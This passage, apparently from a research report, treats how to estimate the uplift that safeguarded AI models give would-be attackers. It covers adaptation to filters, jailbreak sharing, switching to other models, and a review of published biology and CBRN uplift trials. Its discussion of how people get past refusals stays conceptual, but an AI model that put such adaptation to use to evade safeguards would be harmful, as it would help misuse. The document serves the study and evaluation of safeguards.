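The dispute shows that the size of the shift is an empirical question, and economists' small estimates may not carry over to safeguards. According to Rudebusch, a relation can look stable either because the policy hardly changed or because behaviour hardly depends on it. His results were much less reassuring for economies more sensitive to interest rates. Safeguards can change a great deal at once, as when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter, and users notice every block. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability across past changes does not guarantee stability across new ones. Safeguard researchers have one advantage over economists, because they can randomly assign different rules to different people.

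### Doubts about deep parameters

The search for deep parameters also has critics. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimated a model of the American economy in which supposedly fixed parameters could drift. They found that firms' pricing habits changed with inflation, with prices less rigid when inflation was high. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) simulated a model of the same general type and found that a handful of its deep parameters had correlations above 0.3 with the parameters of the central bank's rule. The paper therefore leaves open whether such models avoid the critique.

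A parameter can also appear to drift because another part of the model is wrong. In a *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"* (2008), Cogley objected that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let only one parameter drift at a time. When they let pricing habits change, they held the policy rule fixed, so a real change in policy could have shown up as a false change in pricing. Cogley and a co-author had found that constant pricing habits fitted the data well once they allowed for drift in the long-run level of inflation, though he did not claim that this settled the matter.

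A safeguard study can go wrong in the same way. If researchers assume that persistence is constant and fewer participants succeed after a new filter is added, they may conclude that the filter is too hard for people with little skill, when in fact participants gave up sooner. They need to record attempts and quitting separately from success before they treat either skill or persistence as fixed.

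### A few attackers instead of many firms

Lucas derived his results for large numbers of people who make the best decisions they can with the information they have, and whose individual differences average out. People who want to misuse a model may be few, and some are bad at planning. This is a serious objection to using his method, but a weaker objection to his warning that behavior changes with the rules.

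The Lucas critique requires only that behaviour responds to the rules. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues that a policy can change people's behaviour for reasons unrelated to their expectations, and proposes simulating individual agents to capture this. An attacker might give up because a refusal is discouraging, then start again after reading that somebody else succeeded. Last year's quitting rate can therefore be wrong this year, even if neither decision was a good one.

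Forecasting the new behaviour is harder. The formula for the share who quit assumes that people compare the time an answer would take with what it is worth to them, and a muddled attacker may not. Even if the predicted share is correct, it is hard to predict what a few particular people will do. If 15% of attackers would persist, a group of 1,000 would contain about 150 persistent people, but a group of three would contain none 61% of the time (0.85³).

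### Four related ideas

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, paraphrase Goodhart's law as the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes the public's goal. Suppose a developer counts suspicious messages to estimate how much misuse there is, then starts using the same count to decide which accounts to ban. Attackers learn to avoid suspicious wording, and the count falls even if misuse does not. The Lucas critique applies even when the measure is not a target, as in the inflation example, where nobody was trying to manipulate the unemployment figure.

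Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is the principle that using an indicator for important decisions tends to corrupt the process it monitors. If a company rewarded its safety staff for the number of hours that red-teamers need to find a jailbreak, the staff would have a reason to hire slower red-teamers. The number of hours would then rise as the testing got worse. The staff responsible for the result would be distorting it, even if the attackers had not changed.

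Strategic classification models the problem as a game. Hardt and colleagues begin with a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. In the model, the school publishes its rule, and each family then buys books, even ones nobody will read, if admission is worth the cost. Suppose the school wants families that already own at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to secure a place. If the school sets the threshold at 100, families that started with only 50 can get in. Raising it to 150 keeps out everyone who started with fewer than 100, but many of the families the school wants must then buy books too.

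The school can work this out because it knows what cheating costs and what families want. In Lucas's terms, it knows θ(λ) in advance. Developers rarely know this much about attackers, and they usually keep their filters' rules private. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must estimate a secret rule. A designer who assumes these people know the rule can fail completely, even when the people's estimates are only slightly off.

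A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The bank predicts 10% and observes 12%. It retrains its model, predicts 12% and observes 12.4%, and eventually settles at 12.5%. The forecast is now accurate, but partly because the bank caused some of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and show that a stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error.

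Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that their general results do not require a model of what people want. The results assume that a small change in the predictive model causes only a small change in the data, and that the same predictive model always draws the same response. Attackers who learn and share methods violate the second assumption, because an unchanged filter may face quite different attacks in its second month than in its first.

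### Average behaviour and worst-case search

The Lucas critique and the case for adaptive attacks are both reasons to distrust old results, but they concern different quantities. Lucas asked what a population will do under a new rule, given what it did under an old one. Someone who re-tests a defense looks for the best attack against it and does not estimate how many people would find or use that attack.

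The errors also differ in direction. A static test can overestimate how well a defense works against an adaptive attacker but cannot underestimate it, while a quitting rate measured under earlier rules can be too high or too low, as in the examples of the two filters and the change of stakes. A stronger search for attacks corrects the first error, but correcting the second requires observing people under the new rules or modeling how they decide.

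An uplift forecast needs evidence of how long it takes to get past a filter and how many attackers would think the answer worth that time. A red team can measure the time, but not how many attackers would persist, because its members were hired to keep going. An earlier trial cannot measure this either, because its participants had different stakes and a deadline.

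## Which effect a safeguarded arm should estimate

Before researchers observe people under new safeguards, they must decide which effect to measure. "The effect of the safeguards" can mean the effect on people who carry on as before or on people who have had time to adjust. The two can differ enough to change whether the results support releasing a model.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define an effect by comparing potential outcomes, which are what would happen to the same person under each condition. Researchers cannot observe all of these outcomes, because a participant who gets the safeguarded model does not also go through the trial without it. Random assignment lets them estimate the average effect by comparing group averages.

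With safeguards, the outcome depends both on the system and on what the person does about it. Let Y(s, a) be 1 if a person would succeed at the task under safeguard regime s with behaviour a, and 0 if they would fail. The regime s can be no model, a helpful-only model or a safeguarded model. The behaviour a covers how people word requests, how often they retry and which other tools they turn to. Two kinds of behaviour matter here:

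- a0 is naive behaviour, that of someone who asks plainly and gives up on the model when it refuses.
- a(s) is the behaviour a person settles into under regime s once they have learned how it responds.

Behaviour stays fixed in Y(s, a0) when the safeguards change, but it responds to them in Y(s, a(s)), much as θ(λ) varies with policy in Lucas's equations. The success rates below are invented.

| Condition | Success rate |
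|---|---|
| No model (control) | 10% |
| Helpful-only model | 40% |
| Safeguarded model, naive users | 12% |
| Safeguarded model, adapted users | 30% |

A trial of naive users would suggest that the safeguards remove 28 points of success (40 − 12), which is 93% of the uplift. Against adapted users they remove only 10 points (40 − 30), a third of it. The difference is the 18 points that users regain by adapting:

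(12 − 40) + (30 − 12) = −28 + 18 = −10

This assumes that people with a helpful-only model have nothing to adapt to, but they also improve with experience. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One expected complete novices to gain little from a model at first but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

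A real safeguarded arm is likely to contain both adaptive and naive users. If a third of participants adapted fully and the rest stayed naive, the arm would show 18%.

Economists have measured similar gaps in field experiments. *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores* (Das, Dercon and colleagues, 2013) found that test scores in India and Zambia rose when schools received grants that families had not expected. Grants that families expected had no effect, most likely because families cut their own spending to match. An unexpected grant is like a new safeguard facing users who have not adapted to it, and an expected grant is like a safeguard whose users have.

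Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, gave Tanzanian farmers modern or traditional cowpea seed, and only some of the farmers knew which they had. Those who knew they had modern seed harvested no more than those who did not know what they had, while those who knew they had traditional seed harvested much less. Differences in effort explained the whole effect that an ordinary trial would have attributed to the seed, and the usual measurements missed most of those differences. Safeguard researchers cannot hide the treatment this way, because participants can see a refusal.

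Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg (2012) explain in *Selective Trials* that a standard trial can be sound for its own participants, but if researchers cannot observe effort, the result may not carry over to people who try harder.

### Refusals, bans and switches as intercurrent events

Drug trials have a standard vocabulary for stating which effect a trial targets. It comes from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common technical requirements. An estimand is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. To define one, researchers specify the treatments, the population, the outcome, the summary figure (such as a difference in success rates), and how they will handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment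 starts that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists, such as stopping a medicine, taking an additional one, or dying.

In a safeguarded arm, the main intercurrent events are refusals, bans and switches to another model. Refusals fit this category imperfectly because refusing is part of what a safeguarded system does. Researchers could instead include refusals in the definition of the treatment and count only the participant's reaction as an intercurrent event. A ban ends use of the model, but unlike death, it leaves an outcome to measure, because a banned participant can still finish the task by other means.

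ICH treats leaving the study as a cause of missing data, not as an intercurrent event. It advises researchers to record the reason, because a patient "lost to follow-up" may have stopped a treatment that was not working. Similarly, someone who leaves a safeguard trial after ten refusals may have left because the model kept refusing.

ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events. Applied to safeguards, they work as follows.

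| Strategy | Refusal | Ban or switch | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Ignore it | Ignore it and count any later success | How many people succeed once they have access? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the model had answered | Estimate the result with no ban or no other model | How many would succeed if the event could not happen? |
| Composite variable | Count it as failure | Count it as failure | How many succeed without the event? |
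| While on treatment | Count success only up to the first refusal | Count success only up to the event | How many succeed before the event? |
| Principal stratum | Compare only people who would persist after one | Compare only people who would stay with the model | How much does access help people of that kind? |

The choice of strategy matters a good deal for refusals. If researchers count every refusal as a failure, the trial becomes much like a static test, because a participant who tries again and gets the answer still counts as having failed. The hypothetical strategy is unusually easy to apply here, because researchers can directly observe what happens without refusals in a helpful-only arm.

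For bans and switches, suppose the 100 adapted participants in the invented example divide up like this:

| What happened | People | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the model | 70 | 20 |
| Got banned | 10 | 3, of which 2 came before the ban |
| Switched to another model | 20 | 7, all after the switch |

The treatment policy strategy gives a success rate of 30%. Counting bans and switches as failures gives 20%, and counting successes before the event gives 22%.

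A hypothetical estimate depends on assumptions that the trial cannot check. Without another model to switch to, the 20 switchers might have done no better than the control arm, which would make the overall rate 25%. If they had stayed with the assigned model and done as well as the other 70, the overall rate would be about 29%. ICH wants researchers to state exactly which hypothetical scenario they mean. For example, "if the participant does not use another model" could mean that none is available or that the participant does not want one.

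The composite strategy makes sense when a patient stops a drug because of side effects, since stopping is itself a bad result. But an attacker who switches may still get what they wanted, as seven of the 20 did. A developer that counted those seven as failures would credit its safeguards with preventing attacks that succeeded elsewhere.

The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to carry out, because nobody knows which people in the control arm would have stayed with the model. Of the 70 people who stayed, 29% succeeded, which is 19 points higher than the 10% in the whole control arm. But if people who would stay succeed 15% of the time unaided, access adds only about 14 points for them. ICH suggests that a run-in period before random assignment can sometimes identify such a group. In a safeguard trial, everyone could first do a harmless task with a model that sometimes refuses, but this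 would also give them practice at getting round refusals.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* defines the intention-to-treat effect as the effect of assigning people to a treatment, whatever they then do. Researchers count everyone in their assigned arm, including participants who close the chat at the first refusal or finish the task with outside tools. This matches the treatment policy strategy, so the safeguarded arm's rate is 30%.

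The per-protocol effect is the effect the treatment would have if everyone followed the study's instructions. Researchers often estimate it by dropping participants who didn't follow them, which can badly distort the result. *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* (Cole, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a trial of hormone injections to prevent premature birth among 800 pregnant participants with HIV. The injections made no difference, with a risk ratio of 1.00. Cole and colleagues then imagined that most of the higher-risk participants in the injection group had missed too many injections. Dropping everyone who missed too many lowered the ratio to 0.74, as though the injections worked. Reweighting the remaining participants to correct for their lower risk brought it back to 1.02.

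Dropping participants from a safeguarded arm could distort the result in either direction. Excluding people who quit at a refusal leaves a more determined group and makes the model look more useful, while excluding people who turned to outside tools may remove the most resourceful participants and make it look less useful. The arms also lose different people, because hardly anyone using a helpful-only model has a reason to quit. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* describes the same problem in medicine, where some treatments are harder to stick to than others and the patients who comply in each arm are unlikely to be comparable.

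Cole and colleagues add that a trial has one intention-to-treat effect but a separate per-protocol effect for each definition of breaking the protocol. A safeguard trial might define it as quitting after one refusal or as quitting after five. Attackers follow no protocol, so researchers have no basis outside the trial for choosing between these definitions.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with an estimate of the effect on compliers as a check. In its example, people are compliant if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. By that rule, someone who left because of refusals is non-compliant, even though driving people away is one purpose of safeguards. The usual calculation divides the difference between arms by the share who complied. If the 70 who stayed are the compliers, a 20-point difference becomes 20 / 0.7, or about 29 points.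 This is valid only if assignment didn't affect the non-compliers' outcomes, which is false if refusals led some of them to find a better tool.

Intention-to-treat analysis is cautious when a trial aims to show uplift, but it has a serious weakness when a developer wants to show that a safeguarded model adds nothing. Participants who give up on the model go back to the same search engine as the control arm, which makes the two arms' results more alike. Drug researchers face the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains that including patients who did not take their medicine dilutes the difference between groups and makes "no worse" easier to show. In the invented example, naive users produce a gap of only two points, which a small trial could not distinguish from zero.

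Per-protocol analysis is a poor remedy because it loses the benefits of random assignment. Researchers should give participants reasons to keep trying during the trial and report, alongside the main result, how many quit, switched or got banned. ICH recommends similar supporting figures for drug trials.

### When one participant's jailbreak reaches others

The calculations so far assume that each person's result depends only on their own access and behaviour. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, as happens when a participant finds a jailbreak and passes it on.

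Suppose 5% of people with the safeguarded model find a universal jailbreak on their own. People who have it succeed 40% of the time, and everyone else 12%. People who work alone succeed 13.4% of the time. In a group of 20 who share everything, the chance that somebody finds the jailbreak is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the success rate rises to 30%. In a group of 100 it is almost 40%, so the safeguards barely lower the success rate, even though nobody has become more skilled or patient.

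Assigning individuals at random within such a group gives another figure. If ten of the 20 get the model, those ten succeed about 23% of the time, because fewer people are looking for the jailbreak. If they also share the model's answers with the control participants, those participants do better and the measured uplift shrinks.

*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) points out that interference leaves no single obvious average effect to estimate. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes four effects that the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined. Suppose controls always succeed 10% of the time because a jailbreak is useless without the model. In the group of 20, the four effects are:

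- Direct effect: one person gains access while everyone else's access stays the same. With half the group using the model, this is 23 − 10 = 13 points.
- Indirect effect: other people's access changes while one person's stays the same. For someone who already has the model, going from half the group to all of it adds 30 − 23 = 7 points.
- Total effect: the direct and indirect effects together, 20 points.
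- Overall effect: the average for the whole group compared with a group where nobody has the model. This is about 7 points at half access and 20 at full access.

Researchers can estimate these effects by randomly assigning whole groups to different rates of access, then randomly choosing who gets access within each group. This works if people share only within their own group. A jailbreak posted publicly can reach every user of a product, so the whole user population becomes one group, with no other group to compare it with.

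A trial that keeps its participants apart therefore estimates the effect on people who work alone, and it can greatly understate the effect of releasing the model to everyone. Paskov and colleagues found in interviews that longer, more realistic trials carry a higher risk that participants will share methods, while short, tightly controlled ones may not reflect real use. Sharing is a nuisance to prevent in most trials, but it is part of the effect that matters for a release decision, to the extent that attackers share methods in practice.

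### One day, one month and one year after release

The effect also depends on when researchers measure it, because attackers learn, developers patch, and other companies release new models. Yₜ(s, a) is the outcome at time t after release. These figures are again invented.

| Time since release | Control | Helpful-only | Safeguarded | Uplift from safeguarded model | Removed by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
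| One day | 10% | 40% | 12% | 2 points | 28 points |
| One month | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |
| One year | 25% | 45% | 28% | 3 points | 17 points |

In the first month, attackers learn to get past the safeguards. Over the following year, the developer patches the best-known methods, and another company releases a capable model that anyone can download. That model raises the control arm's success rate to 25%. The safeguarded model now adds only three percentage points, but attackers succeed more than twice as often as they did on the first day.

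A late measurement can also miss earlier harm, because a patch in the sixth month does not undo an attack in the second month. For severe harms, the share of attackers who have succeeded by a given date is more informative than the success rate on that date.

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform with a model now and how well they would perform after a few more years of practice. Another, preparing a cybersecurity trial, noticed that the same model refused far more requests after an update. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in the trial, the comparison between arms may still be valid, but it estimates the effect of a changing system over that period. This can be an advantage if the question is about a product that its developer regularly patches. The regime s must then refer to the whole policy, including how often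 the developer patches, and not just the filter on the first day.

### The effect for a release decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer should estimate how much more often people succeed with the safeguarded model than without it, after both groups have adapted. In symbols, the estimand is the average of

Y_T(safeguarded, a(safeguarded)) − Y_T(no model, a(no model))

where Y_T is 1 if the person has succeeded by date T. In the invented example it is 20 points. The date should be late enough to cover the period before the developer can reconsider the release.

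The treatment policy strategy fits this estimand because the harm from an attack is the same whichever tool the attacker finished with. Both arms need access to the same outside tools. If only the safeguarded arm could use another model, the successes of the seven people who switched would count as uplift from a model that had refused to help them.

A practical objection is that trials can observe a(safeguarded) only for the students and professionals who, as Paskov and colleagues report, stand in for real attackers. Two teams that imitated an attacker's incentives differently could get quite different results for the same model, while the naive figure is easier to reproduce.

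The adapted figure may also exaggerate the average risk. If only one would-be attacker in six adapts and the rest stay naive, the safeguarded model in the example adds five points, not 20. A developer that acted on the 20-point figure might withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

These are reasons to publish the naive figure as well and to estimate how many attackers would adapt, but they are weak reasons to base the decision on naive behaviour. When a single success could cause a catastrophe, the few people who persist may account for most of the harm, and a trial of naive users provides almost no information about them.

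### The effect for comparing two safeguards

The control arm matters less when a developer is choosing between two filters. Holding user behaviour fixed so that only the filter differs can put the filters in the wrong order. Suppose naive users succeed 12% of the time against filter A and 15% against filter B, while adapted users succeed 24% of the time against A and 18% against B. A test with naive users would favour A, even though B is harder to get round.

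A better comparison holds participants' time, incentives and starting skill constant and lets participants adapt to whichever filter they face. It should also use a hypothetical strategy for switching, by making other models unavailable. Otherwise, people who fail against either filter can succeed with the same other models, which reduces the measured difference between the filters. If everyone who failed could switch to a model that gave them a 25% chance of success, the rates would be 43% for A and 38.5% for B, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to 4.5. ICH allows a similar choice in drug trials, where researchers may select an estimand more sensitive to differences between treatments.

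The ranking of two filters can depend on the time budget. One might hold up better over two hours and the other over two weeks, so researchers should compare them at several budgets rather than fix one. The naive comparison is still useful if most misuse comes from people who never retry, or if engineers want to know which plain requests a filter misses.

Real attackers can use other models, which is an objection to excluding them from the evaluation. If an equally capable model with no safeguards is freely available, both filters may prevent very little harm, even if the gap between them is large. ICH requires researchers to justify a hypothetical condition by its relevance to the decision. Excluding other models is relevant to choosing which filter to install, but a developer that wants to say how much harm the chosen filter prevents needs a second estimate with outside tools allowed.

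## What published uplift trials did about safeguards

Published uplift trials provide little evidence on how people adapt to safeguards, because researchers either removed the safeguards or did not report what participants did after a refusal. Three trials published in 2026 are the most informative. Hong and colleagues report a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. Zhang and colleagues report a trial of written and coding tasks by SecureBio and the company Scale AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the third trial. In it, Amazon's responsible AI team and an outside group, Nemesys Insights, tested whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table also includes Anthropic's virology trial of Claude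 Mythos Preview.

| Trial | People | Time | Pay | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices: 77 with models, 76 with the internet only | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Hourly, plus a completion bonus | Safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core workflow with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people who alternated between conditions, 47 who had one condition each | Up to 13 hours per task | $28 or $50 an hour | On, in several commercial models | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
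| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts in three groups | Six hours, plus four more for one group | Not stated | Not stated | Material uplift in one of four weapon domains |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | 16 hours | Not stated | Mythos Preview was helpful-only | 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

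### Active Site: eight weeks with the filters off

Hong and colleagues' trial estimates what a model's full capability adds beyond internet access, but only roughly, because the models may still have refused some requests even with their safety classifiers off.

A clear null result with the filters off would be reassuring about the filtered product too, because people who gain nothing from an unfiltered model are unlikely to gain anything from a filtered one. This result was less clear, because only four people in the model arm and five in the internet arm completed the core workflow, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the arms ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated gain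 on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A safeguarded arm would have added little to this trial, because there was little uplift for safeguards to remove. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. Growing cells is a routine technique, so there is little reason for a filter to block it.

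The main analysis was intention-to-treat and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. With the filters off, the two arms lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). The per-protocol analysis kept participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions and used their assigned tools at least once. By that rule, someone who tried a model on the first day, gave up on it and kept attending would count as having followed the protocol. In a safeguarded arm, the same rule would group people who kept trying after refusals with people who stopped using the model.

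Participants had eight weeks to learn to use the models, but it is unclear how much they learned. They had four hours of training beforehand and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but could not use the models or study the tasks outside sessions. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and participants' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. In an essay for the evaluation organisation METR, a co-author of the trial points out that such trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, so they may understate what the model could do in practice. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

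The bonus may have encouraged persistence, but Hong and colleagues say only that participants received it "upon completion of the protocol". This could mean succeeding at the tasks or staying until the end of the study.

### Scale AI and SecureBio: several products with safeguards on

Zhang and colleagues compared safeguarded models with the internet alone, which is close to the comparison a release decision needs. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4 (17% / 5%).

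Participants in the trial could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a single tool, so the trial does not estimate what any one developer's safeguards achieve. If one model refused a question, they could put it to another within seconds. If five models each refused half of a set of requests independently, only about 3% of the requests (0.5⁵) would get a refusal from all five. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, so the true figure would be higher, but being able to switch models still weakens each one's safeguards.

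Zhang and colleagues gave four models the task with the longest time limit, a virology design exercise, without a human user, and two refused most or all of the prompts. It was also the only one of the eight sets of tasks on which novices with models did not outscore the control group (0.534 against 0.582). Refusals might explain this, but the researchers think a more likely reason is that they gave both groups the key scientific paper, which left the models less to add. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

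The rules also made it easy to stop early. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes and could finish if they judged they had made no real progress since their last entry. Someone whose model kept refusing could submit a guess and move on, with no bonus to lose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that proper incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on performance in uplift studies.

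The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience with prompt engineering, and some were expert red-teamers. The ten people who did the written tasks worked on them over two months, long enough to learn which model answered which kind of question. The trial's estimate therefore applies to an unknown mix of naive and adapted users.

### Where the 89.6% figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite safeguards. This figure comes from written reflections, not from answers to a question about difficulty. Participants wrote at least a paragraph after each task, and a language model labelled the text using a list of codes. The code "jailbreak difficulty" was for people who described struggling with refusals or safety filters. It applied to 10.4% of participants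 with models, and the 89.6% are those who never received it.

The suggested topics for these reflections did not include refusals or safeguards. The closest was a request to describe times when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". Participants who met a refusal but wrote about something else counted as having had no difficulty, as did those who never met one. The paper's main text is worded more carefully than its abstract, and states that these participants gave no indication of difficulty.

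The figure can't be interpreted without knowing how many people met a refusal, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. If only one participant in ten had met a refusal and all of them had struggled, the figure would still be about 90%. The researchers list 210 tasks but do not say how many a safeguarded model might refuse. At least 68 came from two sets on general laboratory skills and biology research. Filters aimed at weapons would mostly let these through. Other tasks were about dangerous pathogens, and the researchers mention that refusals were not limited to the long virology exercise.

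The coding may also have been unreliable. A separate code for "LLM refusal" applied to 24.7% in the model condition and 22.1% in the control condition, where nobody was supposed to have a model. The published list of codes does not define this code. The results table is described as covering 57 participants, but some of its percentages, such as 70.1%, are impossible with 57 people or fewer. Every percentage in the model column fits a total of 77, so the table may count something other than individual people. The 10.4% would then be 8 out of 77.

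Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. Their accuracy results show that safeguarded products helped novices a great deal, but the 89.6% figure adds little to that evidence. They also suggest that misleading answers may deter people better than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. This is plausible, but their trial did not vary how the models declined.

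The tool's logs may already contain better evidence. They cover every query except those to one research feature, so the researchers could count refusals and see whether people then reworded the request, changed models or stopped. The researchers report each model's share of messages but not what people did after a refusal.

### Amazon's trial and its retest

Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to write attack plans from the point of view of a fictional attacker. One group used only the internet, another used the internet and the model, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model on a second day. The 67 expert graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

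The researchers defined material uplift in advance as an improvement, on at least one measure, that was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. However, no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day includes the benefit of four more hours' work.

Gupta and colleagues do not state whether safeguards were on. They say they ran a controlled test before release and that the results do not describe the deployed product, which suggests that the model lacked some of its final safeguards. At least 96% of the model-assisted plans in each domain involved a conversation with some technical instruction, so refusals did not shut most participants out completely. But the researchers identified these conversations by keywords, which cannot show whether the model withheld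 the most dangerous details. Participants knew the model only by a false name, so they could not have looked up jailbreaks for it.

After the trial, Amazon updated its moderation system and added training data aimed at the kinds of help the model had given. In a retest under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is the closest published result to a comparison of one model before and after its developer strengthened the safeguards.

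The retest is weak evidence of how much the new safeguards reduced uplift. Gupta and colleagues give no scores or sample size for it, and they describe the original radiological result as only slightly above the threshold, so a small change could have brought it below. Because the standard requires statistical significance, a small retest would probably pass even if the safeguards did nothing. If participants had only a few hours, as in the main trial, the retest would mostly measure how naive users respond to the new refusals.

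### Developers' own trials

Few developers had published human uplift trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a survey of seven AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It leaves out a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which Gupta and colleagues list.

The survey includes one of Anthropic's trials on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which was run without safeguards. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days for the task. Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but these ratios are very uncertain because the groups were so small.

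In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted critical failures, meaning errors that would make the whole procedure fail, out of a possible 18. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and no participant's protocol had fewer than two. The system card labels only the Mythos Preview group's model as helpful-only. If the Opus 4.6 group used a version that still refused some requests, part of the difference could come from refusals rather than Mythos Preview's greater ability.

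Anthropic also ran automated tests on both helpful-only and ordinary versions of Mythos Preview, but it generally reports only the higher score. This makes sense for estimating the most a model can do, but it hides the difference between the versions. That difference would give a first indication of how much refusals reduce the model's help, though only for a user who never tries again after a refusal.

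In a smaller independent study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, participants used either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone for a laboratory procedure. The model had safeguards if it was the ordinary product. According to Gupta and colleagues, each arm had five people, which was too few to measure uplift precisely.

### The missing comparison

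No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to use the same model either with or without its safeguards. A 2024 Anthropic trial may have come close. Gupta and colleagues list it as having 30 experts, three arms and two versions of Claude 3, one trained to be harmless and one helpful-only. They report no significant uplift and give no separate figures for the two versions.

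*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how a system handles requests, so it is not such a comparison, despite its title. It tests whether an extra safeguard adds anything to those the model's provider has already built in. Two set-ups using Claude Opus seemed to separate harmful from harmless requests well, but the extra safeguard changed the score by only −4.3 and 0.0 points, so the separation came from the provider's own safeguards. The paper states that this is not evidence of reduced biological risk.

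The comparison is missing partly because it would need a large trial. If 17% of people succeeded with a helpful-only model and 8% with a safeguarded one, a trial would need about 210 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly three times as many as Active Site had. According to the METR essay, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and four people worked on it for more than a year. The essay ranks skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, because most costs are fixed and it is easy to let existing participants use another model. Adding an arm is harder because it needs its own participants.

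Developers' priorities probably matter too. They can use a helpful-only trial to learn whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and a red team to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past. Neither study measures how many people with a harmful goal would give up, but many developers may see no need for a third study that combines the two.

### Models and users that change during a study

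Even a trial with the right arms can be hard to interpret if the product changes during the trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of their interviews with 16 researchers, who between them discussed 16 studies. Seven of these studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from the interviews and rated only one as arising from properties specific to language models: the model or the software around it can change during the experiment, often without notice.

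The researcher who saw refusals increase after a model update had already lost access to the earlier version. The researcher said that an unnoticed update during a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

The available models changed partway through both biology trials with novices. Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the model arm gained access at the same time, so the comparison with the internet arm remained fair. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

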